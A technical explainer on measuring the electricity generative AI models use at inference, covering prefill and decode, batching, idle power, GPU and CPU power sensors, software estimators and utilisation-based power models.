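# Measuring the energy generative AI models use at inference, and how far FLOP counts and training energy can stand in for it

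## How a generative model uses electricity when it runs

A generative AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that combines them with a prompt to produce text, images or video. Training sets these numbers, and each later use of the finished model is called inference. During inference, a machine in a data centre does the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. One answer takes seconds, but people ask for a great many. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite a 2022 Google figure that attributes about three fifths of the company's machine-learning energy use to inference.

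The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of world consumption. The energy used for a single answer is much less certain. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) found that figures for one chatbot answer differ by a factor of about a hundred, mostly because studies count different equipment and different units of work.

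### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, in watts (W). Energy is power summed over time. A device drawing one watt uses one joule (J) each second and one watt-hour (Wh) each hour, so 1 Wh = 3,600 J. A processor drawing 700 W for two seconds uses 1,400 J, or about 0.39 Wh.

That is roughly the energy used for a short chat answer, which Bahi puts at 0.34 Wh, including the server and the building's cooling. An answer from a model that first writes a long chain of reasoning comes to 4.7 Wh, and a single coding agent task comes to 150 Wh.

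The energy a chip uses depends on how long it runs as well as how much power it draws. A chip running at half power for a minute uses much more energy than one running at full power for a moment. A single chat request includes both a short period at high power and a longer one at lower power.

### What happens to a chat request

The server that receives the request has ordinary processors (CPUs) and, usually, several graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs carry out thousands of calculations at once and have their own fast memory, which holds the model's weights. Nvidia's H100, a GPU used in many of the measurements, has 80 GB of this memory and a rated power of 700 W.

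*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CPU starts the work. It handles the web connection, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), schedules the request and tells the GPU what to run. It then has to step in at least once more for every token of the answer. If the CPU is late, the GPU still draws power while it waits. The CPU's work is usually a small part of the job, but in tests that imitated long agent sessions, where the server had kept its earlier work on most of the conversation, splitting the text into tokens took up to about 80% of the time before the first word of a reply.

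The GPU then runs prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. It stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result) to use when generating the answer. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and pushes the GPU to 80–90% of its rated power, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), but it is brief.

Decode follows, and it is slower. The model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token the GPU has to fetch the weights from its memory again, along with the entire KV cache, which has meanwhile grown by one entry. Take Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose weights fill about 15 GB. If the GPU serves one user alone, a 300-token answer means moving some 4.5 terabytes of weights through the chip. (Mixture-of-experts models lighten this load by using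 only some of their weights, the "active" parameters, for any one token.)

A GPU does arithmetic and moves data at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its speed. Work is compute-bound if the arithmetic is slower, and memory-bound if loading data from memory is slower. Prefill is typically compute-bound because each weight, once fetched, is used for every token of the prompt. Decode for a few users is memory-bound because the GPU spends most of its time loading weights and cache entries. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that the GPU draws less power during decode than during prefill, but keeps drawing it over many steps.

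Which phase uses more energy depends on the request. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, write the GPU energy of a group of requests as a fixed part plus a part that grows with the number of tokens N in each answer:

E = E_fixed + N × E_step

Here E_fixed covers prefill and setup, and E_step is the energy of one decode step for the whole group of requests. The test ran Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on Nvidia's H200 with 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The group used 1.19 kJ when each answer was 10 tokens long and 5.93 kJ when each was 512. If energy rises linearly with answer length, each step used about 9.4 J and the fixed part about 1.1 kJ. Prefill and setup would then account for over nine tenths of the energy for the short answers and under a fifth for the long ones.

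*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that prefill contributes a negligible share of the energy, and that total energy rises almost perfectly linearly with the number of output tokens. This describes long answers to modest prompts well, but not cases where a model reads a long document and gives a one-word answer. The linear relationship also breaks down in very long answers, because the KV cache grows with the answer and later steps use more energy than early ones.

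### Why servers handle requests in batches

Fetching 15 GB of weights to produce one token for one person is wasteful, so where they can, servers decode many requests together in a batch. The GPU fetches the weights once per step and applies them to every request in the batch, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. In the Qwen example, a batch of 32 requests cuts each request's share of the weight traffic from 15 GB per token to under 0.5 GB.

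The GPU draws more power with a bigger batch, because more of its circuitry is active, but its output usually grows much faster than its power, so energy per token falls. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia GPU and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Each step takes longer when the batch is large, which makes users wait longer, so an operator that promises quick replies cannot always run at the most efficient batch size.

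Memory also limits how many requests a GPU can process at once. Requests share the model's weights, but each has its own KV cache, which the GPU must read separately. Long conversations and long answers take up more memory, leaving room for fewer requests. On one of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, the Michigan group could run Qwen 3 32B with up to 512 ordinary chats at once, but only 128 science problems, whose answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, compared with about 600 for chat. At those batch sizes, the model used 0.15 J per token in chat and 0.31 J in problem solving. Adding a GPU can reduce the energy used per token by making room for more requests. A single H100 had room for only 64 requests to GPT-OSS 120B, while two H100s had room for 2,048, and the lowest energy per token the group could reach fell by 68%.

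Batching also saves less energy when prompts are long. In the H200 tests, with ten-token answers, increasing the batch from one request to 16 cut energy per token 6.3-fold when prompts were about 500 tokens long, but only 1.17-fold when they were about 4,000. A long prompt already gives the GPU plenty of arithmetic, so adding more requests saves little.

Current serving software uses continuous batching, which admits new requests as soon as others finish. A GPU may be running prefill for one request and decode for fifty others at the same time, and its power draw depends on that mix. Power can't be measured separately for each request, so anyone reporting a request's energy has to choose how to divide the batch's energy among the requests in it.

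### What happens to an image request

Most AI image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three parts. A text encoder runs once to turn the prompt into numbers. The main network then removes some of the noise from a compressed version of the image, and typically repeats this step 10 to 50 times. Finally, a decoder runs once to expand the result into pixels.

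Denoising, the part that repeats, accounts for most of the arithmetic. The usual unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) In the models that Iyengar and colleagues analysed, denoising made up over 90% of all FLOPs even with only ten steps. Many generators also use classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the text more closely but roughly doubles the arithmetic, because the network runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it.

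Each step in generating an image works on the whole picture at once, much as prefill works on the whole prompt. Image generation therefore has no equivalent of decode, and it is mainly compute-bound. The amount of work is known in advance because the user or the software chooses the resolution and the number of steps, whereas the length of a chat answer is unknown until the model stops. Images can also be generated in a batch that starts and finishes together, so Chung and colleagues at Michigan divide the batch's energy by the number of images.

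### Power drawn while nothing happens

A GPU draws static power whenever it is on, plus dynamic power that rises with calculation and memory traffic. A GPU that is 10% busy therefore draws much more than 10% of its peak power, as *Energy Calculus* (2026) points out. This gives batching a second advantage, because the requests in a batch share the static power as well as the weights.

A GPU that is doing no calculations can draw more power when a program has a session open on it. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an H100 at about 72 W with no program using it and about 122 W once a program had opened a session, before any calculation. Loading up to 64 GB of data into its memory then changed the power by less than one watt. The extra 50 W comes from the clock, which rises from 345 to 1,980 MHz when the session opens and stays there. Keeping a tiny model ready therefore takes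 about as much power as keeping a large one ready on the same GPU.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, saw the same pattern during real jobs. One L40S, a cheaper Nvidia GPU, drew around 110 W while a loaded program was idle and around 35 W after the program ended. In a controlled test, the power draw had not fallen after 34 minutes of inactivity.

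Chat services are especially prone to using energy while a model is loaded but inactive, because they keep models loaded for users who arrive in bursts. Lei and colleagues monitored long-running serving jobs on the university cluster and found that these inactive periods accounted for 48% of the energy used while a program was on the GPU. When they replayed recorded request patterns from commercial services on their own GPUs, the share ranged from 7% to 65%. The replays used one model on a fixed number of GPUs of one type, so they are weak evidence about any particular company, but they show how much the timing of requests alone can change the share.

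### Why people use substitutes for measurement

Anyone who controls a server can put a meter on the power supply or read the GPU's built-in power sensor, though the sensor can be inaccurate. A customer of a commercial chatbot can do neither, and sees only the text, the time it took and perhaps a bill for the tokens. The customer isn't told the chip, the batch size or, usually, the size of the model, and few companies publish their own energy figures.

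Of the 134 published estimates that Bahi collected, 98 come from modelling and 22 from measurement. One study supplies 91 of the modelled estimates, so these counts exaggerate how much more common modelling is. Nearly all the measurements are of open models that researchers can run themselves, and only two, both from Google, cover a commercial chat service. For other commercial services, people usually estimate energy use from one of three quantities that they can find out or guess.

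Rated power, also called thermal design power or TDP, is the most power the maker expects a chip to draw under sustained load. It is listed on the data sheet, and multiplying it by time gives an energy estimate. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial services, estimates energy per token from the rated power of the presumed hardware. It assumes the chip runs at 70% of that power unless the vendor discloses a figure, adds a factor for the building, and divides by the observed tokens per second. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) compares response times with those of known GPUs to find a likely match, but it cannot confirm which chips served the requests.

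Another is the number of FLOPs. For a language model a standard approximation is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

and its appeal, as *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) notes, is that the user needs only two numbers. The tokens are on the bill. The parameters are a problem, because makers of proprietary models almost never disclose them. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), written for researchers in educational AI, suggests assuming 100 billion active parameters for a leading model and 2 trillion FLOPs per joule. An exchange of 1,000 tokens then takes 200 trillion FLOPs, or 100 J, which is about 0.03 Wh. If the true parameter count is three times the guess, the estimate is three times too low. The authors offer the method as an order-of-magnitude figure and recommend it mainly because researchers can apply it to any model.

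The third is the energy used in training. Most past assessments of AI's electricity use dealt with training, so figures already exist, and regulation may produce more. Under the *Model Documentation Form* in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report training energy in megawatt-hours but, for inference, only the number of operations in a benchmark task. Authorities see either figure only on request. A training figure may also not be a direct measurement. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) reports that many, including those Meta published for its Llama models, are calculated by multiplying rated power by hours of GPU time.

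## Reading power from GPUs, CPUs and whole machines

Researchers who run a model on their own machine can read the power directly instead of relying on substitutes such as FLOP counts. They can use a sensor on the graphics card, counters in the CPU, meters on the cables inside the case, or a meter at the wall socket. Each covers a different set of parts, so two correct readings of the same job can differ by a quarter or more.

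### What each instrument measures

Most Nvidia cards measure their own power with shunt resistors, which have a very low, known resistance and sit in the path of the incoming current. The voltage across the resistor divided by its resistance gives the current, and the current times the supply voltage gives the power. If the voltage across a 5-milliohm resistor is 50 mV, the current is 10 A, and the power from a 12 V supply is 120 W. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found these resistors on most of them. The oldest and some of the cheapest had none, and these cards can only estimate power from how active the chip's circuits are.

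Programs read the sensor through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The nvidia-smi command uses the same library and prints the reading as text. The reading covers the entire board, including the memory as well as the GPU chip.

Many cards also keep a running total of the energy they have used, in millijoules. Subtracting the total at the start of a job from the total at the end gives the job's energy without any sampling. Vellaisamy and colleagues used this counter because their GPU's power readings were one-second averages, too slow to capture a short burst of decoding. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that the older workstation cards it tested lacked the counter, but that Blackwell server cards had it, even though nvidia-smi's list of fields had suggested they did not. The counter is worth checking against the power reading occasionally, since a user reported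 that the two disagreed on an idle GPU in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*.

AMD's cards have their own sensors, which seem to vary in what they cover. In *PowerSensor3*, van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) found that the sensor on an AMD W7700 agreed closely with an external meter. ESAIL, a laboratory at Heidelberg University, found that the reading on an AMD RX 7900 GRE was about 20 W too low, and that the energy for training two small image models differed from the external meter's figure by 11.7% and 15.9%. The lab attributes this to AMD's software reporting the chip's power, while the meter also covers losses in the board's voltage regulators.

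The usual instrument for CPUs is Intel's Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), a set of energy counters. One counter covers the whole processor package and, on most server chips, another covers the main memory. Early versions estimated energy from the processor's activity, but newer server chips measure it. Reading RAPL usually requires administrator rights, and some machines have no equivalent. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search through every standard interface on an Asus desktop with an Arm CPU and a Blackwell GPU. The only energy figure available was the GPU's power reading, so software could not measure the energy used by the CPU or the memory.

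A meter on the internal supply lines measures a card's power from outside, so it is a good check on the card's built-in sensor. It has to cover both the power cables and the slot that holds the card, since the slot can supply up to 75 W. Van der Vlugt and colleagues designed an open-source meter of this type that costs less than €100 in parts and takes 20,000 readings a second. On an Nvidia card, it recorded brief dips in power that NVML missed.

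A wall meter counts everything the machine draws, including its fans, its drives and the heat lost in the power supply. It leaves out the building's cooling and says nothing about which part used the power. Many servers also have a management chip that reports total power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes how its authors combined that figure with NVML and RAPL to find the power that no component sensor covers:

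P_others = P_system − P_GPU − P_CPU − P_memory

Fans, voltage conversion, drives and the motherboard all fall into this remainder.

### How accurate the GPU's own sensor is

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations, up to the H100. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern. For the cards on their own bench, they also compared the readings from the GPU's built-in sensor with those from a meter on the supply lines.

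When the power was constant, each card's reading rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the true power, but the slope was slightly wrong. The error was therefore proportional to the power, usually within ±5%, whereas Nvidia's documentation gave it as ±5 W. The two are equal at 100 W, but at the H100's rated 700 W, 5% is 35 W.

Sensor error probably varies from card to card because no two resistors are exactly alike. A card's error stays the same from one program to the next, so the sensor can reliably show which of two programs draws less power on the same card. A measured difference of a few percent between two cards may come only from their resistors.

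Timing can cause much larger errors. The A100 and H100 produce a new power reading every 100 ms, but each reading averages only the last 25 ms, so the sensor misses 75% of the run. Yang and colleagues discovered this by switching the load on and off with a period of 100 ms. On an RTX 3090, a gaming card, the reading stayed flat, halfway between the high and low power levels, as it should if it averages the full 100 ms. On an A100 the reading swung between high and low because the 25 ms window sometimes fell on the busy part of the cycle and sometimes on the quiet part.

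This has little effect on a steady load, since the power draw in any 25 ms is much like the draw the rest of the time. It matters most when the load changes in step with the sensor. The user can't shift the sensor's cycle, which starts when the machine boots. For a load that repeated every 100 ms, the errors in the A100's energy figures had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding a few 25 ms pauses between repetitions reduced the standard deviation to below 5%, because the window then fell on different parts of the work.

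On the H100, the 25 ms window applies to the "instantaneous" reading. The default reading is an average over one second, so if a program runs for 300 ms, most of the average covers the time before it started. The average may also leave out parts of that second. Yang and colleagues describe it as a running average of the instantaneous readings, and if that holds on the H100, it combines ten separate 25 ms windows.

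To reduce these errors, the group recommends running a program 32 times in a row or for at least five seconds, with eight evenly spaced pauses if the sensor has gaps. It recommends doing this four times, with a random delay before each trial, then discarding the readings taken while power was still rising and shifting the rest in time to match when the program ran.

The group tested this on nine programs, including an image classifier and BERT, an older language model that does not generate text. Running each program once and using the sensor's reading as is gave an average energy error of 39.27%. The recommended method reduced it to 4.89%. The paper's headline 35% reduction is the difference between these two numbers in percentage points. The remaining error was close to each card's resistor error, and correcting for that brought it to nearly zero.

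A language model that answers requests for several minutes already does most of the repetition, so a simple measurement of a long run should have an error well below 39%. A large error is more likely when measuring a single short answer.

### Newer drivers and newer GPUs

Newer drivers solve part of the problem. Since March 2023, they have let users choose between the one-second average and the instantaneous reading. On the RTX 3090 and similar cards, the instantaneous reading covers the full 100 ms without gaps. Van der Vlugt and colleagues checked both options against their meter on a newer card, the RTX 4000 Ada, during a job of about two seconds. The instantaneous reading followed the meter reasonably well, but the average responded too slowly to give a usable energy figure. But the A100 kept its 25 ms window under every driver that Yang and colleagues tried.

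Newer hardware does not always give better power readings. On the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU (the H100's generation) with a CPU in one module, the power reading averaged only 20 ms of GPU activity in every 100 ms. Its "instantaneous GPU power" reading also included the CPU's power. Nvidia's current manual lists power for the whole module separately, and its section on power readings gives no accuracy figure.

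Yang and colleagues tested no GPUs newer than Hopper, so their results don't show whether Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 have the same gaps. It is also unclear whether the energy counter avoids these gaps. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* treats the counter as exact because it adds up energy in hardware, while *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) applies the 25% warning to it. Yang and colleagues tested power readings, so their results don't settle the disagreement. A researcher could settle it by running a load that repeats every 100 ms and comparing the counter's total with a meter's.

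The H100's built-in energy readings seem accurate for longer jobs. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained small image models on a server with four H100s and compared the built-in readings with those from a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. For single passes through the training data, the energy reported by NVML had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's figure for the GPU. A high correlation can still hide a constant percentage error, but the two sets of values also did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

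### Taking a measurement

The first step is to write down the full serving configuration, along with the driver version and clock speed, because changing any of them can change the result. Some researchers also lock the clock speed so it can't drift between tests.

The machine then needs a warm-up. In tests by van der Vlugt and colleagues, the RTX 4000 Ada jumped to 95 W when work began and reached about 120 W only as its clock sped up. Temperature also affects power. *Kareus* (2026), which measures small pieces of training jobs, pauses for five seconds between tests so that each starts with the GPU below 32°C. A busy server is always warm, so for inference it makes more sense to send requests until power and speed settle. The longest warm-up in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) took 14 minutes.

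The researcher next measures the idle baseline, which is the power the same machine draws with no requests. Vadari found that an open session raises a GPU's idle power, so the researcher should note whether a model was loaded at the time.

The measurement has to start and end with the work. A CPU hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so the measuring program must wait for the GPU to finish before it records the end time. A graph of the power doesn't reliably show when the work starts and ends. *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs* (Arafa, ElWazir and colleagues, 2020) describes a calculation that took 0.28 seconds, but the power took about 22 seconds to rise and return to its idle level.

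During the run, the program collects power readings, often ten a second. Polling faster than the sensor updates only repeats the same reading. Calling NVML directly is better than running nvidia-smi repeatedly. When Kocher and colleagues used nvidia-smi, 39% of the passes through the training data had ten readings or fewer, although passes lasted about 12 seconds on average and should have had well over a hundred. For single passes, the correlation between nvidia-smi's figures and the meter's was only 0.64. For full training runs it rose to 0.99, but nvidia-smi's figures were still consistently low. The median run on one GPU used 67 Wh, and the median error was 8.3 Wh.

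The last step is to turn the readings into energy. Suppose a GPU handles one group of requests in exactly two seconds and the program reads its power every half second. (The numbers are invented, and the interval is longer than usual to keep the example short.)

| Time (s) | Power (W) | Energy since the previous reading (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 120 | – |
| 0.5 | 620 | 185 |
| 1.0 | 400 | 255 |
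| 1.5 | 400 | 200 |
| 2.0 | 380 | 195 |
| Total | | 835 |

Each entry in the last column is the average of two neighbouring readings times the half second between them. The first is (120 + 620) / 2 × 0.5 = 185 J. This method, the trapezoidal rule, treats power as changing linearly between readings. The total of 835 J is about 0.23 Wh.

A simpler method is to multiply the average of all five readings, 384 W, by two seconds. That gives 768 J, which is 8% lower, because it counts the first and last readings as much as those in the middle. With hundreds of readings, the difference almost disappears.

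The GPU rarely finishes its work at the exact moment of a reading. If it had finished at 1.8 seconds, the program would use the readings on either side to estimate the power at that moment as 388 W. The last piece would then be 0.3 seconds long and add 118 J, bringing the total to 758 J.

No formula can recover a power spike that starts and ends between two readings. The researcher therefore repeats the whole run and reports both the average and how much the results vary.

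### Checking software estimates against a wall meter

Many published energy figures come from software that automates this work. CodeCarbon, a popular example, sums NVML's figure for the GPU, RAPL's figure for the CPU and an estimate for memory. A simpler tool, the ML Emissions Calculator, multiplies a fixed power for the processor by the running time.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared both with a cheap plug-in meter, using a camera to read its display. The comparison covered 50 models on one workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090: 30 image classifiers, which ran for two minutes each, and 20 language models, which answered prompts for 15 minutes each. The largest model had about 24 billion parameters. Fischer ran each test three times and averaged the results.

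CodeCarbon's estimates reflected the differences between models fairly well but were consistently 20–30% too low. The fixed-power method overestimated energy use for small models and underestimated it for large ones, with errors of up to about 40% in either direction.

Most of CodeCarbon's shortfall probably comes from leaving out the power supply's losses, the motherboard, the fans and the drives, all of which the wall meter counts. The runs were long enough for timing errors to average out, which leaves the sensor's error of around 5%. Even for a GPU drawing 450 W, that is only about 23 W, while the gap between CodeCarbon and the meter often exceeded 100 W. CodeCarbon's figure can therefore be nearly right for the processors and still much too low for the whole machine.

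The size of the gap depends on the machine, so there is no single correction factor. On the four-H100 server, Kocher and colleagues found that CodeCarbon read only 10.3% below the meter, partly because two errors happened to nearly cancel out. The version they used counted 3 W for every 8 GB of memory, or 750 W for the server's 2,000 GB, when the memory drew about 12 W. It also left out around 800 W used by parts that have no sensor. On a similar server with much less memory, the same software would have read far too low. Kocher and colleagues suggest measuring the missing power once on each machine and adding it to later readings, which cut the largest error to 6.6%.

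Fischer's fixed-power estimates used the calculator's figure of 300 W for the RTX 4090, but Nvidia rates the GPU at 450 W. The most demanding language model drew 534 W at the wall, so 300 W was about 44% too low, while 450 W would have been only 16% too low. For small models, the correct rating would have produced a larger error. Where 300 W was 40% too high, the machine was drawing about 214 W, and 450 W would have been more than double that. The test therefore shows that one fixed number can't fit both small and large models, but the exact errors partly reflect the calculator's incorrect rating.

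Fischer also ran the image classifiers on the CPU alone. For nearly all of them, the absolute error per 1,000 images was more than ten times as large as on the GPU. In the worst case, it was 5,225 J on the CPU, compared with 12 J on the GPU. A CPU usually takes much longer to process the same images, so the same error in watts adds up to far more energy.

### When to subtract idle power

Some studies report all the energy a machine used during a job. Others first subtract what it would have used while idle:

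E_extra = E_measured − P_idle × time

In the two-second example, an idle power of 120 W would account for 240 J of the original 835 J, leaving 595 J. The 835 J is the total energy used while the job ran, and the 595 J is the energy the job added.

Subtracting idle power makes sense if the machine would have been on anyway, as with a desktop computer that someone uses all day. It also helps in studies of the calculations themselves. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* subtracts 76.7 W for an idle A100 when comparing small programs that run on the GPU. Arafa and colleagues measured the energy of single instructions by running the same program with and without each one and taking the difference, which also removed the energy used by the surrounding code.

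Subtracting a GPU's idle power can change which of two programs looks more efficient. Suppose program A draws 200 W for ten seconds and program B draws 300 W for six. A uses 2,000 J and B uses 1,800 J, so B looks more efficient. If the GPU draws 120 W when idle, subtracting that leaves 800 J for A and 1,080 J for B, so A looks more efficient. If the GPU stays on for the full ten seconds either way, A is the better choice, because B's six seconds of work and four seconds of idling use 2,280 J in total. If the GPU can start another job as soon as B finishes, B is better.

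A commercial chat service has to keep its servers on between requests, so they draw power even when idle. Subtracting that idle power from the measurement for each answer leaves out part of the energy the service uses. An estimate of a service's total electricity use or emissions should therefore include idle energy, both during and between requests. Lei and colleagues found that idle energy can be a large share of the total.

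Subtracting idle power from a wall reading is also a common way to isolate the GPU, but it works only if the rest of the machine draws the same power throughout. This held in *Processing Energy Modeling for Neural Network Based Image Compression* (2023), where the wall meter and nvidia-smi readings differed by a nearly constant amount across 440 tests on a desktop computer, with a correlation of 0.9986. But on the server that Kocher and colleagues used, the parts without sensors drew 783 W when idle and 941 W when the CPU and memory were under heavy load. Subtracting the idle figure during such a load would have added 158 W to the GPU's share.

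## Inferring power from utilisation or rated power

A company that rents a GPU in the cloud can rarely attach a power meter to it, but the company knows how long its job ran and may be able to see how busy the chip was. It can estimate the chip's power draw from utilisation or assume that the chip drew its rated power throughout.

### Three meanings of utilisation

NVIDIA's manual page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the GPU utilisation that nvidia-smi prints as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one program was running on the GPU. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. A program that uses a small part of the chip counts as much as one that uses all of it, so the figure doesn't measure how well programs use the GPU, as *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) notes.

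The share of peak FLOP/s compares the arithmetic that a chip does with the maximum on its data sheet:

share of peak FLOP/s = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) / peak FLOP/s

Researchers often call the share of a GPU's peak FLOP rate that a model achieves "model FLOPs utilisation", or MFU. Others use "utilisation" for the share of its rated power that a GPU draws, which is 50% for a 700 W GPU drawing 350 W.

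A GPU can be active nearly 100% of the time while reaching less than 1% of its peak FLOP/s. One example is Qwen2.5-7B, which has 15 GB of weights, answering a single user on an H100 NVL. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) lists this GPU's memory bandwidth as 3.9 terabytes per second and its peak as 835 trillion FLOP/s. The GPU has to read all the weights for each token, so it can generate at most 260 tokens a second. Each token takes about 15 billion FLOPs, so the GPU performs at most about 4 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.5% of its peak. nvidia-smi would still show utilisation close to 100%, because some program is running on the GPU almost all of that time.

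Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured a similar gap while training small language models on an AMD MI210. AMD's own utilisation figure stayed at 100% at every batch size, but the GPU drew 72 W with a batch of one and 148 W with a batch of 128. It reached 1.2% of its peak FLOP/s at the smaller batch size and 44.3% at the larger.

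More detailed tools can still overstate how much useful work a chip is doing. Using Nvidia's profiler, Siavashi and colleagues measured about 72% utilisation of the chip's processing units during the main matrix calculations when Qwen3-14B was decoding 32 requests at once. But the H100 processes these matrices in blocks of 64 rows, so with 32 requests, half of each block held no real tokens.

Operators can estimate a whole fleet's share of peak FLOP/s without changing their customers' programs. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) derives it from the GPU's clock speed and a counter that records matrix-unit activity.

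### From utilisation to power

The simplest model draws a straight line between a server's idle power and its power at full load:

P = P_idle + u × (P_max − P_idle)

Here u is utilisation, from 0 to 1, and P_max is the power the server actually draws at full load. Fan, Weber and Barroso, in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer* (2007), tested this model on Google's servers, with u as the fraction of time the CPU was active. They also showed why P_max should be measured. The component ratings for one server added up to 251 W, including power supply losses, but the server drew only 145 W when running their most demanding programs.

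*16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024) provides typical values for current CPU servers from a standard benchmark. Servers released since 2022 drew an average of 303 W per processor at full load, and 2024 models drew about 26% of their full-load power when idle. A server with two processors might therefore draw 600 W at full load and 150 W when idle. If power rises linearly with utilisation, this server would draw 150 + 0.4 × 450 = 330 W at 40% utilisation, or 330 Wh over an hour. Taking 40% of 600 W would give only 240 W, because it assumes that an idle server draws no power.

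Real servers don't follow the line exactly. Fan and colleagues found that a curve fitted better, with power rising faster at low utilisation and then levelling off:

P = P_idle + (2u − u^1.4) × (P_max − P_idle)

For the same server at 40% utilisation, the curve gives 385 W, 55 W more than the line. The exponent of 1.4 came from Google's machines of the time, and newer processors have differently shaped power curves. Many can switch off shared parts of the chip only when they are completely idle, so power jumps when the first task arrives. A processor may also raise its clock speed under full load and draw disproportionately more power.

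In the benchmark results, idle power fell from an average of 70% of full-load power in 2006 to 16% in 2017, then rose again. A value of P_idle taken from another server can therefore be far off.

Calibration avoids most of these errors. The operator runs typical programs at several levels of load, measures the power each time and fits a line or curve to the results. Fan and colleagues did this once for each type of machine, then compared the estimates with metered power for groups of a few hundred servers. After they removed a constant offset, mostly from network switches, the error was below 1%. Errors for individual machines were larger but partly cancelled across the group.

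Google later automated the process. In *Power Modeling for Effective Datacenter Planning and Compute Management*, Radovanovic, Chen and colleagues (2021) modelled power as three straight-line segments, for low, medium and high CPU use, and refitted them every day to the previous week's metered data. The average error was below 5% for more than 95% of the company's power distribution units, each of which typically supplies a few thousand machines. The method worked even where some machines were GPU servers, whose power can depend only weakly on CPU use. Radovanovic and colleagues explain that those servers' power varied little, so it had little effect on the total. That may not hold in a data centre full of GPUs running chat models, where power can change a lot with demand.

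For GPUs, the choice of u matters more. Enskat and Wiesner used the share of peak FLOP/s as u and fitted straight lines relating it to power in nearly 3,000 training runs on six GPUs. With one line per GPU, the average error ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. A separate line for each combination of GPU, numerical precision and batch size cut the error to about 1%, though they calculated that figure on the same runs used to fit the lines. No single line worked for every GPU, because each extra percentage point of peak FLOP/s added 1.2 W on the MI210 and 4.5 W on an A100.

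On some of the Nvidia cards, the share of time active predicted power better than the share of peak FLOP/s did. On the A100, it explained 87% of the variation in power, compared with 74% for the share of peak FLOP/s. A cloud customer who has only the nvidia-smi figure can therefore get a useful estimate if someone has calibrated it on the same type of GPU with similar work.

The lines based on peak FLOP/s failed when the GPU was mostly waiting for memory. With a batch of one, the A100 reached only 0.4% of its peak FLOP/s but still drew 189 W, 62% of what it drew with a batch of 128. A single line for each GPU underestimated the data-centre cards' power by 70 to 120 W in such cases. Decode is also memory-bound, so the same problem should affect chat models, although Enskat and Wiesner tested only training.

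The number of requests in progress may be a better guide to power during inference. In *From Servers to Sites*, the measured power of an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B rose sharply when a request arrived, stayed level during decode and fell when a request finished. *The 1/W Law* (2026) fits a curve to H100 power at batch sizes from 1 to 256, with an error below 3%. The curve runs from 300 W to 600 W on a GPU rated at 700 W. The paper labels 300 W as idle power, but Vadari measured only 122 W on an idle H100 with a session open. The 300 W is therefore probably the power of a lightly loaded GPU, and would overstate the power used between requests.

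### Dividing a shared server's power among jobs

Several customers often share one server, and each wants to know its own part of the power. Suppose that job A uses 30% of the CPU in the 600 W server and job B uses 10%. The linear model gives 330 W in total, made up of 150 W of idle power and 180 W that depends on use. Dividing the 180 W by CPU use gives 135 W to A and 45 W to B. There is no equally obvious way to divide the idle power:

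| Treatment of the 150 W idle power | Job A (W) | Job B (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Divide it by CPU use | 247.5 | 82.5 |
| Divide it by reserved capacity (half each) | 210 | 120 |
| Leave it out | 135 | 45 |

Dividing the idle power in proportion to reserved capacity makes sense if each customer has paid to keep half the server available, because B's reservation prevents anyone else from using that half. Dividing it in proportion to use assigns less to B and makes A responsible for some of the capacity that B reserved but left empty. If both customers leave out the idle power, 150 W of real consumption goes uncounted.

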